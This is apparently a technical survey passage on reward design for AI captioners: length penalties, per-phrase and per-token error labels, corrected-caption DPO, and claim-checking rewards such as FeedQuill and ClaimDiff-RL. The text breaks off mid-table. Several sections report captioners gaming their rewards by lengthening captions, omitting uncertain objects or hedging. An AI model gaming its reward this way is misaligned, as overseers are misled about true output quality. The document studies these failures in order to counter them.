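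True captions are a useful addition to the reward model's input if they are already available. Only the reward model uses them, so the captioner doesn't need them after training. But five short captions mention only a small part of what is in a photograph. If the captioner adds a kettle to a kitchen scene, a caption such as "a kitchen with white cabinets" doesn't show whether the photograph contains one.

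### Length in audio captions

In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025) trained a small audio captioner from Qualcomm, with about 15 million parameters, intended for devices with little memory. Their reward model feeds the outputs of CLAP, which matches audio with text as CLIP matches images with text, into a small network that gives a score between 0 and 1. They trained the reward model on pairwise choices with a Bradley-Terry loss, then used self-critical training on the captioner with this score in place of CIDEr.

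In the first experiments, the captioner mostly gamed the reward by writing longer captions. Hegde and colleagues responded with a penalty. If $L$ is the length of a caption, $L_e$ the expected length and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, the new reward is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{L_e}{L}\right)\max(0,\; L - L_e)$$

They set $L_e$ to 13, and $\lambda$ to 0.4 for the public AudioCaps dataset and 1.0 for the company's own recordings. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a 15-word caption is 2 words over and loses $0.4 \times (1 - 13/15) \times 2 \approx 0.11$. A 26-word caption is 13 words over and loses $0.4 \times (1 - 13/26) \times 13 = 2.6$.

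| Length in words | Penalty with λ = 0.4 | Penalty with λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 2.45 |
| 26 | 2.60 | 6.50 |

The researchers kept the score between 0.01 and 0.99, so no caption can score more than 0.98 above another. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty cancels that entire range at 20 words. A word or two of extra detail can still bring a net gain, but a caption of 26 words can't, whatever its score. If the score had no upper limit, the captioner might still find a long caption that scores high enough to outweigh the penalty.

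The penalty applies only to captions that are too long, so it would not have stopped the collapse to ":description". This is why some later rewards limit both how short and how long a caption can be. The penalty also doesn't fix the reward model's other weaknesses. For example, a captioner can still raise its reward by choosing words that the reward model overrates.

The researchers compared the retrained captioner with the original by counting how often each one's caption won, judged once by the reward model's scores and once by people who listened to the clips. They separated ordinary clips from difficult ones. For the company's recordings, a clip counted as difficult if annotators had found both candidate captions inadequate. For AudioCaps, the difficult clips were the 250 with the lowest scores on an automatic metric.

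| Clips | Change in average reward | Wins according to the reward model | Wins according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, ordinary | −0.004 | 51.8% | 48.0% |
| AudioCaps, difficult | +0.054 | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| Company recordings, ordinary | +0.102 | 64.5% | 53.4% |
| Company recordings, difficult | +0.157 | 69.9% | 59.1% |

The reward model overstates the improvement in every row. It does so by 4 to 5 points on AudioCaps, where training raised the reward only a little or hardly at all, and by about 11 points on the company's recordings, where the reward rose most. This pattern is consistent with early over-optimisation, when quality is still improving but by less than the reward implies.

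The result reverses on ordinary AudioCaps clips, where the reward model slightly favoured the retrained captioner and people slightly preferred the original. Four annotators judged 250 pairs for this dataset, so their result of 48.0% could easily be chance. The reward model's scores were also mixed. The retrained captioner won slightly more than half of the comparisons but had a lower average reward, which can happen when the wins are narrower than the losses.

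The human evaluation result for the company's ordinary recordings is also uncertain. Seven annotators judged 30 clips each, about 210 in all, so the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way. The 59.1% on difficult clips is better evidence of a real improvement. For one AudioCaps recording of bees, the original captioner wrote "a person is snoring", while the retrained one correctly wrote "a continuous buzzing of an insect". But the researchers chose the difficult clips because existing captions for them were poor, so almost any change to the captioner had a good chance of helping.

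Hegde and colleagues suspect they had too little preference data for AudioCaps. From the public datasets, they kept only the pairs on which all four raters had agreed. This removes noise, but it also removes the close calls that a reward model needs in order to learn to compare two decent captions. With 1,178 training pairs from AudioCaps alone, the retrained captioner won 43.6% of human comparisons on the ordinary clips. Adding pairs from a second dataset brought the total to 2,422 and the win rate to 48.0%. Both training sets are close in size to the 2,000 comparisons below which Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing, although those models judged text and did not start from CLAP.

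## Human feedback on individual errors

A vote or rating judges a caption as a whole. A detailed caption of 150 words may make 15 claims, and if one of them is false, the label "bad" doesn't identify it. The *credit problem* is that a reward model or captioner trained on this label has to infer which words led to it, and may link it to length or style instead.

A rater might prefer "A woman is talking on a cell phone" to "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" because the photograph shows no bench. The vote would be the same if the rater simply preferred shorter captions or full sentences. Labels on each phrase would help distinguish between these reasons.

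| Phrase in the rejected caption | Label on the whole caption | Labels on each phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A woman | bad | true |
| talking on a cell phone | bad | true |
| while sitting on a bench | bad | false |

Training on the whole-caption label makes all 12 words less probable, although seven of them belong to true phrases. With enough data, some of this mistaken penalty averages out because the same true phrases also appear in captions that raters like, but the effect of a dataset-wide pattern, such as a preference for long captions, does not. Phrase labels penalize only the other five words, and caption length no longer explains the penalty.

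### Labels on passages

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 detailed image descriptions generated by InstructBLIP, a vision-language model. Annotators divided each description into passages and marked each passage as accurate, inaccurate, analysis (interpretation rather than description) or unsure. About 30% of InstructBLIP's text was hallucinated.

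The researchers used the labels in two ways. The first was fine-grained DPO, which needs no preference pairs. Let $s_\theta$ be DPO's implicit reward for one passage, given the image and the text before it. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma(s_\theta)\ \text{ for an accurate passage}, \qquad -\log\sigma(-s_\theta)\ \text{ for an inaccurate one}$$

and training ignores the other passages. Accurate passages therefore become more probable than they were under the starting model, and inaccurate ones less probable, even when both come from the same description. This reduced InstructBLIP's hallucinations by 41% in human evaluation.

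The second use was a reward model that picked the best of 64 sampled descriptions, which reduced hallucinations by 55%. It also reduced hallucinations in captioners whose errors it had never seen, by 57% for mPLUG-Owl but only 15% for LLaVA. Selection did better than fine-grained DPO on InstructBLIP, but it requires generating 64 descriptions for every one that a user reads.

These results are for 2023 models, but researchers still use the dataset. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026), for instance, uses it to test a new reward model that detects hallucinations.

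Marking a passage as false doesn't show what the correct wording would be. If training makes the model less likely to write "bench", it may become more likely to write "chair", which may be just as false.

### Corrected captions

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues asked annotators to replace the false parts of a model's image descriptions. In one example, the model describes a clock tower with a clock face on each side, a time of 11:50, and orange and pink flags. The annotator changed this to a clock face on the front, a time of 15:26, and red, green, yellow and blue flags, and left the rest alone. The original and corrected texts form a preference pair that differ mainly where the errors were.

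The first version of the dataset had 1,400 such pairs. The corrected texts averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41% of corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

The training method, dense DPO, gives corrected words more weight. It replaces the log-probability of a caption in the DPO loss with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right], \qquad N = n_u + \gamma\, n_c$$

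Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $n_u$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of unchanged and corrected tokens. Dividing by $N$ stops longer captions from scoring differently merely because they have more tokens. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 5, so if 10 of 64 tokens are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 16% to 48%.

Training started from Muffin, a model with 13 billion parameters, and took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions that named an absent object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. The share for LLaVA-RLHF, which used 10,000 ranked pairs, was 38.1%. People also checked answers to 146 prompts; 50 asked for image descriptions, and the rest were mostly short questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of hallucination.

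| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Human-written answers to image questions only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Full method, but with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Full method, with dense DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Half of the overall improvement came from the question-answering data, which contains no corrections. The corrections produced the other half, and all of the improvement on objects. Dense DPO's extra weight on corrected words contributed little. Plain and dense DPO differed by three answers out of 146, and plain DPO did better on numbers.

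The weighting makes only a small difference because words before the first correction have the same probability in both captions. They cancel in plain DPO, so the loss already concentrates on what comes after. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the form of the data. Yu and colleagues also trained the model on 2,200 ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, which reduced the hallucination rate about as much as 200 corrections did.

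Corrections also seem to reduce hallucinations of objects that would be plausible in the scene. In images of living rooms, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated common living-room objects at a rate of 41.8%, compared with 25.2% for the same objects across all images. For the model trained on corrections, the rates were 8.0% and 5.5%.

Li and colleagues showed that a text-only model can rank most pairs in the later, larger dataset. Yu and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that corrections remove irrelevant differences in wording and so prevent reward hacking.

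Later work has also cast doubt on the weighting. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on corrected video captions and scored the results with BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference caption in runs of up to four words. The starting model scored 3.7, dense DPO 8.8, plain DPO 9.0, and simple imitation of the corrected captions 12.0. BLEU favours imitation because it rewards the reference's wording, but it doesn't obviously favour plain DPO over dense DPO. Deng and colleagues go further than dense DPO in one part of their method for image pairs, scoring only the edited words, which amounts to making $\gamma$ infinitely large.

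### Corrections the captioner would not write

Imitation may do well for another reason. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO has trouble learning from a corrected caption that the starting captioner would almost never have written. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem, a caption whose probability starts close to zero stays there unless its reward is enormous.

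The DPO loss can also down-weight such a pair too early. Suppose an update raises the corrected caption's probability from $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-40}$ and leaves the rejected caption's probability unchanged. At $\beta = 0.1$, the corrected caption's implicit reward rises by 4.6, and the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.01, even though the captioner still has practically no chance of writing the corrected caption.

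This is a matter of degree, since a language model gives every word some probability, and any particular long caption is improbable. A correction from "11:50" to "15:26" may be fairly easy to learn if the captioner already gave the right time a reasonable probability, but a correction that uses a word the captioner never uses is harder to learn.

The remedy is to fine-tune the captioner on the corrected captions before running DPO. Yang and colleagues used 4,800 samples, with corrections from GPT-4V instead of people. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate was 13.26% lower on AMBER and 5.39% lower on Object HalBench than with the previous best method, which used 16,000 samples.

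### A score for every token

The Token-Level Detective Reward model gives a score to each token of a caption. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, avoided the cost of human error marks by creating the errors themselves. They started with captions written by people or assembled from human answers about an image. A language model that couldn't see the image then changed one or two details. The changes covered eight types of error:

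- spatial relations, such as left and right
- attributes, such as colour
- attributes attached to the wrong object
- the identity of an object
- counts
- small or background objects
- written text in the image
- added negations, such as a soldier with no sword

A second prompt checked that each edit had changed the meaning in the intended way. Comparing the original and edited texts shows which tokens are wrong, so nobody has to label them. The model is a vision-language model with a new output layer that estimates the probability that each token is correct.

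With PaliGemma-3B, a small model from Google, it classified 98.6% of tokens correctly. But more than 95% of tokens are right, so a model that approved every token would also score over 95%. Its average precision at finding wrong tokens was 41.3%, where 100% would mean ranking every wrong token as more suspicious than every right one.

The researchers judged whole captions by rejecting any with at least one flagged token. They compared this method with a model trained on the same data but with one label per caption. They also tested a version with a frozen projection, the layer that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language part can use. The table shows the percentage of captions each version judged correctly, for five of the eight types and overall.

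| Type of error | One label per caption | Label per token | Label per token, projection frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 74.1 | 60.2 | 51.8 |
| Counts | 71.0 | 73.9 | 68.1 |
| Attributes on the wrong object | 88.1 | 90.6 | 85.0 |
| Attributes | 89.8 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Small objects | 79.0 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| All eight types | 81.1 | 83.1 | 79.4 |

Tuning the projection helped most with spatial relations, counts and attributes assigned to the wrong object, which all require looking closely at how the image is arranged. Fu and colleagues think the tuned projection makes the model attend more to the image and catch more wrong tokens. Tuning added 3.7 points overall, while switching from caption labels to token labels added only 2.0, so finer labels alone don't make a reward model use the image.

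Token labels made the model worse at spatial relations. The researchers suspect the cause was the rule that a whole caption counts as wrong if one token is flagged. Spatial errors are also hard to assign to a single token. In "the cup is left of the plate", the mistake could be the word "left" or the order of the two objects.

The experiments use the model to find errors, but not as the reward in reinforcement learning, so it's an open question how a captioner would exploit these scores under heavy training. The model flagged 25 of GPT-4V's 800 captions. When it also pointed out the suspect words, GPT-4V revised 21 of the 25, and human evaluators judged 12 better and 2 worse. Without the word-level hints, GPT-4V revised 15, and evaluators judged 2 better and 2 worse. Benchmarks such as *HalDec-Bench* (2026) now test detectors of this kind on errors made by real captioners.

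### How much text should share the credit

A token is often too small a unit to judge as true or false, and a whole caption is too large. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared text units of several sizes in reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A model annotated 5,000 images for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object, and people checked samples for every kind until they found no errors.

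Their method divides each caption into sub-sentences and rewards each one separately:

- A sub-sentence that names an absent object gets a penalty, whatever else it contains.
- One that names no listed object gets a small penalty.
- Any other earns a reward for the objects it names, mostly for those the caption hasn't mentioned before.

The reward for a sub-sentence applies only to the tokens in it, so an invented bench at the end of a caption doesn't lower the probability of a correct description at the beginning.

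Sharing one hallucination penalty across the whole caption lowered the hallucination rate to 4%, but the captioner covered far fewer objects. A shared reward for both accuracy and coverage raised coverage, but also raised the hallucination rate to 17%. Assigning credit to individual objects made training unstable, and both coverage and the hallucination rate rose. When credit was assigned to each sub-sentence, the share of named objects that were absent fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, and coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6%.

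The improvement also depended on having enough labels, since a true claim gets no reward if the annotations can't confirm it. With labels for only MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object, the same method barely changed either figure on the longer list, leaving them at 11.6% and 52.0%.

Long and colleagues also applied Yang and colleagues' method to this newer captioner. The method lowered a combined score for accuracy and coverage on AMBER from 76.5 to 67.8, so its success on LLaVA-1.5 didn't carry over. Sub-sentence credit raised the score to 82.8.

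### The cost of good error marks

Finding every mistake in a caption takes more time and skill than choosing between two captions. Cen and colleagues wanted video captions of 200 to 400 words, which can take a person more than ten minutes to write. In their process, a model drafts the caption, and a person explains in a written critique what is wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then revises the caption, and the person adjusts the critique until the revised caption is accurate.

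The project hired only people with experience in filmmaking, motion design or similar work. More than 600 applied and took six exams covering over 150 videos. About 3% passed, and they then had a month of paid training. Reviewers checked every critique and earned bonuses for finding errors, while annotators earned bonuses for work without any. The project produced about 20,000 sets, each containing a draft caption, a critique and a final caption.

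A reward model trained on reviewed critiques preferred the corrected caption to the draft 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for one trained on critiques from before the review. *GAVEL* (2026) also assigns both an annotator and a reviewer to each sentence. Its annotators explain each error in words and draw a box around the part of the image that shows it. The training set has about 35,000 sentences, averaging 25 words.

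Better draft captions can be harder to check. For *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), people corrected model-written captions that averaged 770 words. They found the drafts impressively good but said it was hard to stay vigilant, and subtle errors in prepositions were common.

Highlighting suspicious words can save annotators time. Fu and colleagues found that three annotators correcting model-written captions averaged 110.7 seconds per caption without word-level highlights and 32.8 seconds with them, but they didn't compare the quality of the corrections. In a separate check on captions from three models, the detector's sentence-level miss rate was 9% to 11%. An annotator who looks only at the highlighted words will miss those errors too, which may account for some of the time saved.

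### What counts as an error

Annotators can agree about what is in an image and still disagree about what to correct. In the clock-tower example, the annotator kept the original caption's closing description of the flags as "a festive touch". Cen and colleagues' guidelines exclude such remarks because other annotators may not share the impression, while M-HalDetect gives them a separate label. Captioners trained on these different datasets will learn different standards.

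Short, clear claims are easier to check. Hu and colleagues had two volunteers check 150 claims that an automatic system had marked as supported by the image. The volunteers agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88) and confirmed 142 claims; the other 8 were unconfirmed or ambiguous. In a second sample of 150 sentences marked as contradicted, 8 were ambiguous or described something partly hidden, and another 3 were true of the image but conflicted with a faulty reference caption. Agreement might be lower if annotators had to find the errors in a long caption themselves.

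*VCap* lets annotators mark a claim as undecidable, for example because the object is blurred or the claim is subjective. A forced choice between true and false would make the labels for these cases noisy.

Instructions also affect automatic judges. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, took 8,386 existing pairs in which one response was meant to correct the other. Two judge models checked whether each correction was a clear improvement, and a pair passed if either judge approved. The judges rejected 568 pairs under the original instructions and 1,254 after two worked examples were added.

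The same researchers tried to make serious errors count for more than minor ones. They required a larger margin between the two responses when the rejected one had worse errors:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta - \lambda \bar{S}]\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-probability ratios in DPO, and $\bar{S}$ is the severity on a scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, severity has almost no effect. At the start of training, a pair with a minor error ($\bar{S} = 1/3$) has a gradient weight of 0.504, and one with a major error ($\bar{S} = 1$) has 0.512. The mixed results are therefore unsurprising. On Object HalBench, plain DPO reduced the share of descriptions that mention an absent object from 53.0% to 37.7%. The version with severity margins reached 36.0%, and the one with checked pairs reached 40.3%.

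### Omissions

Annotators can underline a false phrase in a caption, but they can't underline a fact that the caption leaves out. If a captioner loses reward for false phrases but not for missing facts, it can avoid the penalty by omitting doubtful details.

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measures how much of the benefit of preference training comes from naming fewer things. It covers four publicly available versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained to hallucinate less. All four named fewer kinds of object per caption than the original (2.1 to 2.8, compared with 3.2), although most of their captions were nearly as long. Lee then made the original model stop earlier, by raising the probability of the end-of-caption token, until it covered the same share of objects as each trained version.

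In the RLAIF-V version, false object mentions fell from 14.4% to 3.4% of all object mentions. The original model reached about 7.7% just by stopping earlier, which is 61% of the improvement. Across three of the versions and two sets of images, early stopping reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement. The fourth version had improved little, and it showed no measurable gain at equal coverage.

Making the trained versions write more recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost object coverage, and nearly all the added mentions repeated objects already named. None of the four was trained on errors marked by people, so this is indirect evidence about M-HalDetect and RLHF-V. But those datasets also concentrate on false content, and a captioner trained on them could likewise avoid errors by mentioning fewer objects.

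Annotators report omissions when asked. For *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time* (2025), annotators rewrote model captions with as few changes as possible and were told to treat a missing key element as an error. The most common change was adding information, which they did in 73% of captions. *VCap*'s annotators rank captions separately for accuracy and completeness.

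Cen and colleagues' critiques also cover omissions. To test the effect of incomplete critiques, the researchers removed one necessary correction from each critique that had any, then trained on the result. The reward model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

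## Rewards that check each claim against the image

Reinforcement learning on 10,000 images, with eight sampled captions of each, produces 80,000 captions, far too many for people to check claim by claim. Several research groups have therefore given the checking to other models. Their methods differ, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. A language model splits the caption into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own.
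2. A vision-language model looks at the image and decides whether each claim is true.
3. A model looks for important facts that the caption leaves out, using a reference caption or a list of questions about the image.
4. A formula turns the results into a reward.

This gives separate figures for claim precision and recall, so a designer can choose how to weigh one against the other.

### DCScore and DeCapBench

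Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, built a test and a training method from these steps. The test, DCScore, uses a long reference caption that people have split into facts. A language model splits the new caption into claims and matches them to those facts. GPT-4o then checks each claim against the image and answers yes or no.

Precision is the share of claims that are true, as before. For recall, let $P_{\text{true}}$ be the set of true claims, $O$ the facts in the reference and $Q$ the claims that match one of those facts. Then

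$$\text{recall} = \frac{|Q| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}{|O| + |P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|}$$

The term $|P_{\text{true}} \setminus Q|$ counts true claims about things that the reference doesn't mention, so a captioner gets credit for them. If a caption makes 8 true claims and 6 of them match the reference's 12 facts, the term raises its recall from 6/12 = 0.50 to 8/14 = 0.57. DCScore combines precision and recall into an F1 score for all claims and another for the purely descriptive ones, and averages the two.

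The extra term lets a caption raise its recall by adding trivial claims. If the caption matched the same 6 facts and added 40 true but trivial claims, its recall would be 46/52 = 0.88, although it would still omit half of what the reference writer thought worth mentioning.

DCScore had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of 500 captions, while the best older metric reached 0.42 and CIDEr 0.05. DCScore needs detailed references, since short MSCOCO-style ones lowered the correlation to 0.55. References written by GPT-4o did nearly as well as human ones, at 0.65, which is encouraging for rewards that rely on model-written references.

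DeCapBench applies DCScore to 400 images with long, carefully edited descriptions. Its ranking of captioners had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a ranking of 13 models based on public votes on image descriptions.

### FeedQuill's two reward models

FeedQuill, the training method, uses claim checks to build preference pairs. It samples several captions of an image and splits them into claims. Several open vision-language models then label each claim as correct or incorrect, and their combined labels determine each caption's share of correct claims, $c_p$. In each pair, the caption with the higher share is the preferred one.

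Used alone, these pairs would favour short captions, because captioners make more mistakes in long ones. Ye and colleagues therefore build a second set of pairs, in which the caption with more claims (a count they call $c_r$) wins, whether or not the claims are true. Suppose one caption makes 4 claims, all true, and another makes 12, of which 9 are true. The short caption wins on precision, by 1.00 to 0.75, and the long one wins on richness, by 12 to 4.

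A single reward model trained on both sets would get contradictory labels for this pair and could learn only a compromise. FeedQuill trains a separate reward model on each set and adds the two models' scores during reinforcement learning with PPO. The researchers tested each reward separately on LLaVA-1.5.

| Reward | DeCapBench, 7B | DeCapBench, 13B | LLaVA-Bench, 7B | LLaVA-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
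| None | 24.50 | 25.55 | 65.3 | 72.8 |
| Precision only | 25.21 | 26.23 | 67.3 | 74.3 |
| Richness only | 10.03 | 15.11 | 46.2 | 56.9 |
| Both | 34.52 | 37.73 | 76.0 | 78.3 |

Rewarding only richness did great damage, because a captioner can make more claims by inventing things. Rewarding only precision added less than a point on DeCapBench, while rewarding both added 10 to 12 points.

Ye and colleagues also report a 40.5% reduction in hallucinations on a test called mmHal-V. That figure matches the rise in LLaVA-1.5-7B's score, from 1.85 to 2.60. The score is a grade for the answers, so the rise doesn't show that the model made 40.5% fewer false claims. The improvement was larger on CHAIR, which does count errors, where the share of captions naming an absent object fell from 47.8% to 5.1%.

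RLAIF-V, an earlier dataset that also uses automatic checks, gave almost the same mmHal-V score (2.59) and a CHAIR rate of 8.5%. FeedQuill's clearest advantage is on DeCapBench, where RLAIF-V reached only 28.21. This benchmark favours FeedQuill because it scores captions in much the same way as FeedQuill's reward. But it also penalises omissions, so FeedQuill's captioner can't have earned its higher score just by naming fewer objects. With a stronger starting model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, FeedQuill raised the DeCapBench score from 43.49 to 55.65, above GPT-4o's 53.44, but raised mmHal-V only from 2.94 to 3.10.

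FeedQuill checks claims only when it builds the pairs. During training, the captioner's scores come from reward models, which must have learned to check claims themselves but could still learn to judge by wording. They can't learn to spot traces of deliberate editing, because both captions in a FeedQuill pair are ordinary model output. The reward models transfer fairly well to other data. On held-out pairs from six other preference datasets, the model trained for precision was right 75.2% of the time on average, while models trained on any one of those datasets averaged between 54.6% and 64.5%. But the precision model's accuracy on one of the six was only 55.2%, which is close to chance.

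### Captions that say less

FeedQuill's richness reward discourages captions that avoid errors by saying less, but a judge model that gives each caption a single mark may not. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter captioner. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-32B to imitate long captions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had written for two million images, then used GRPO on 10,000 of those images. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro saw the image and marked each sampled caption from 0 to 10. In another, it also saw a reference caption.

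In both runs, the reward climbed quickly while the captions became much shorter. Hallucinations fell and omissions rose, especially in the run without references. CAPability, a public benchmark, scores captions on nine aspects such as objects, counts and colours. The captioner's average F1 was 69.5 before reinforcement learning, 67.9 after training on marks given with a reference, and 65.8 after training on marks given without one.

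The researchers had told the judge to consider coverage, to avoid rewarding length, and to penalise hallucination more than omission. The last instruction may explain part of the shift, but a judge can also easily overlook an omission.

### A list of differences

The main method in *ClaimDiff-RL* asks the same judge for a list instead of a mark. The judge receives the image, the captioner's caption and a reference caption, also by Gemini 3 Pro. It compares the two texts to find differences, then uses the image to settle each one. Every entry in the list records:

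- the aspect, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs
- what each caption says about it
- whether the image supports one caption, both or neither
- the type and severity of any error in each caption

False claims are the most severe errors, with a default weight of 1.6, followed by missing or incomplete facts at 1.25 and lapses of style or tone at 1. The judge uses the reference only as a hint about where to look, and the reference can lose a comparison. If the captioner mentions a true detail that the reference lacks, the judge can record an omission by the reference.

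Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E$ the total weight of the captioner's errors, $E_{\text{ref}}$ the total weight of the reference's errors and $w_{\max}$ the largest weight. The researchers tested two rewards:

$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E - E_{\text{ref}}}{2\, w_{\max} D}, \qquad R_{\text{actor-only}} = 1 - \frac{E}{w_{\max} D}$$

The relative reward is above 0.5 when the captioner's errors weigh less than the reference's. Its published formula also limits the fraction $(E - E_{\text{ref}})/(w_{\max} D)$ to between −1 and 1, but this has no effect because the fraction is always in that range. The actor-only reward ("actor" means the captioner) ignores the reference's errors, although the reference still affects which differences the judge finds.

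In an invented example of how the two rewards treat extra detail, the judge finds five differences. The captioner made one false claim and one omission, and the reference has two omissions.

| Caption | Relative reward | Actor-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.478 | 0.644 |
| With a true detail that the reference lacks | 0.547 | 0.703 |
| With a false detail instead | 0.398 | 0.536 |

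If the captioner is unsure of the detail, including it raises the relative reward on average when the detail is at least 54% likely to be true, and the actor-only reward when it is at least 64% likely. The gap between these thresholds widens as the captioner improves. The actor-only reward is an average over the differences, so a guess raises it only if its chance of being true is higher than the current reward. A captioner whose reward is already 0.9 has to be 90% sure. Under the relative reward, a captioner as good as its reference needs to be only 56% sure, because a true detail also adds an omission to the reference's errors.

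### Empty comparisons and hedged claims

Both rewards give a fixed neutral score when the judge finds no differences ($D = 0$), where the actor-only formula would otherwise divide by zero. They don't give full marks, even though the caption has no recorded errors, because that would encourage short or vague captions, which may give the judge little to dispute.

A captioner can also avoid errors by hedging. "The awning might be red or orange" is harder to call false than "the awning is red". The researchers instruct the judge to count a hedge as an error when the image is clear, and to accept it when the image is ambiguous. They then multiply the reward $R$ by a penalty for excessive hedging:

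$$R \;\to\; R \cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\; n_{\text{hedge}} - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n_{\text{hedge}}$ is the number of phrases such as "possibly", "appears", "roughly" and "hard to tell", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, one for every 90 words. A 200-word caption may contain two. If it contains seven, it has five too many and keeps about 61% of its reward. The trained captioner used 1.75 such phrases per hundred words without the penalty and 0.89 with it.

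This penalty depends only on the caption's wording, so it also applies to hedges that the image justifies. A caption for a blurred photograph may need more than one "possibly" every 90 words, and blind readers in particular have no other warning that a detail is uncertain.

### The price of fewer hallucinations

The table compares the captioners from *ClaimDiff-RL* on CAPability. It shows the average F1 over all nine aspects, along with two aspects that had some of the largest changes.

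| Training | Average | Object counts | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| Single mark, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 |
| Single mark, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 |

The relative reward was the only one that raised the average score. It also produced the longest captions and kept omissions low, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. The actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucination without a large rise in omissions, but it lost some accuracy on text in images and on style. Gemini 3 Pro, which supplied both the references and the judgements, scored 75.7 on average.

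The severity weights control the balance more directly. The researchers trained the captioner with the relative reward and three sets of weights, without the hedging penalty. They measured errors per caption on 160 images with human reference captions.

| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
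| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With equal weights, a wrong guess about something in the reference is penalised no more than leaving it out, so the reward does not discourage such guesses. From the first row to the last, false claims fall by 0.86 per caption and omitted facts rise by 0.43, so the captioner avoids two false claims for each extra omission. This ratio falls from about 2.1 in the first step to 1.75 in the second. A service for blind readers and a company labelling training data might reasonably choose different rows.

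Gemini 3 Pro also counted the errors for this table, using the human captions as references. When it judged the relative-reward captioner's output without them, it found 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52, and 0.44 omissions instead of 0.80. The captions were the same, so the judge missed more errors without the references. This helps explain why scores given without a reference led to the shortest captions.

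The judge looks for differences between the caption and the reference, so it misses errors they share, such as both mentioning a kettle that isn't in the image. Shared errors could be fairly common here, because the captioner learned to write from Gemini's captions and Gemini also wrote the training references.

### Questions or a second caption

CCCaption, a system by Tang and colleagues, rewards completeness without needing a reference caption. Four vision-language models write questions about each image, of which about ten remain after filtering, and a small judge model answers them from the caption. To reward correctness, CCCaption splits the caption into at most five statements, and another small model scores each one against the image.

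*VCap* compares the caption being scored with a reference caption, called a witness, and uses the image to settle differences between them. The judge lists apparent omissions and contradictions, checks them against the image, and then gives three scores from 0 to 10. The reward is therefore the judge's summary of a claim-by-claim comparison, not a count of claims.

| | Tang and colleagues | *VCap* |
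|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of questions answered from the caption | Mark for covering what the reference and image contain |
| Correctness | Average score of up to five statements | Mark for avoiding false claims |
| Weight on completeness | 5% | 40% |
| Weight on correctness | 95% | 50% |
| Other | None | 10% for text quality |

CCCaption's 95% weight on correctness is less extreme than it looks, because GRPO responds to differences between captions of the same image. Most captions contain few hallucinations, so their correctness scores are probably close together, and with a small weight on correctness, completeness would determine almost every comparison.

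Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward alone and with both. The table shows results on images from two benchmarks, ChartQA (charts) and OCRBench (text in images). "Answers" is the accuracy of a judge model answering questions from the caption, and "Correctness" scores how free the caption is of hallucinations.

| Reward | ChartQA answers | ChartQA correctness | OCRBench answers | OCRBench correctness |
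|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.00 | 64.53 | 50.16 | 82.32 |
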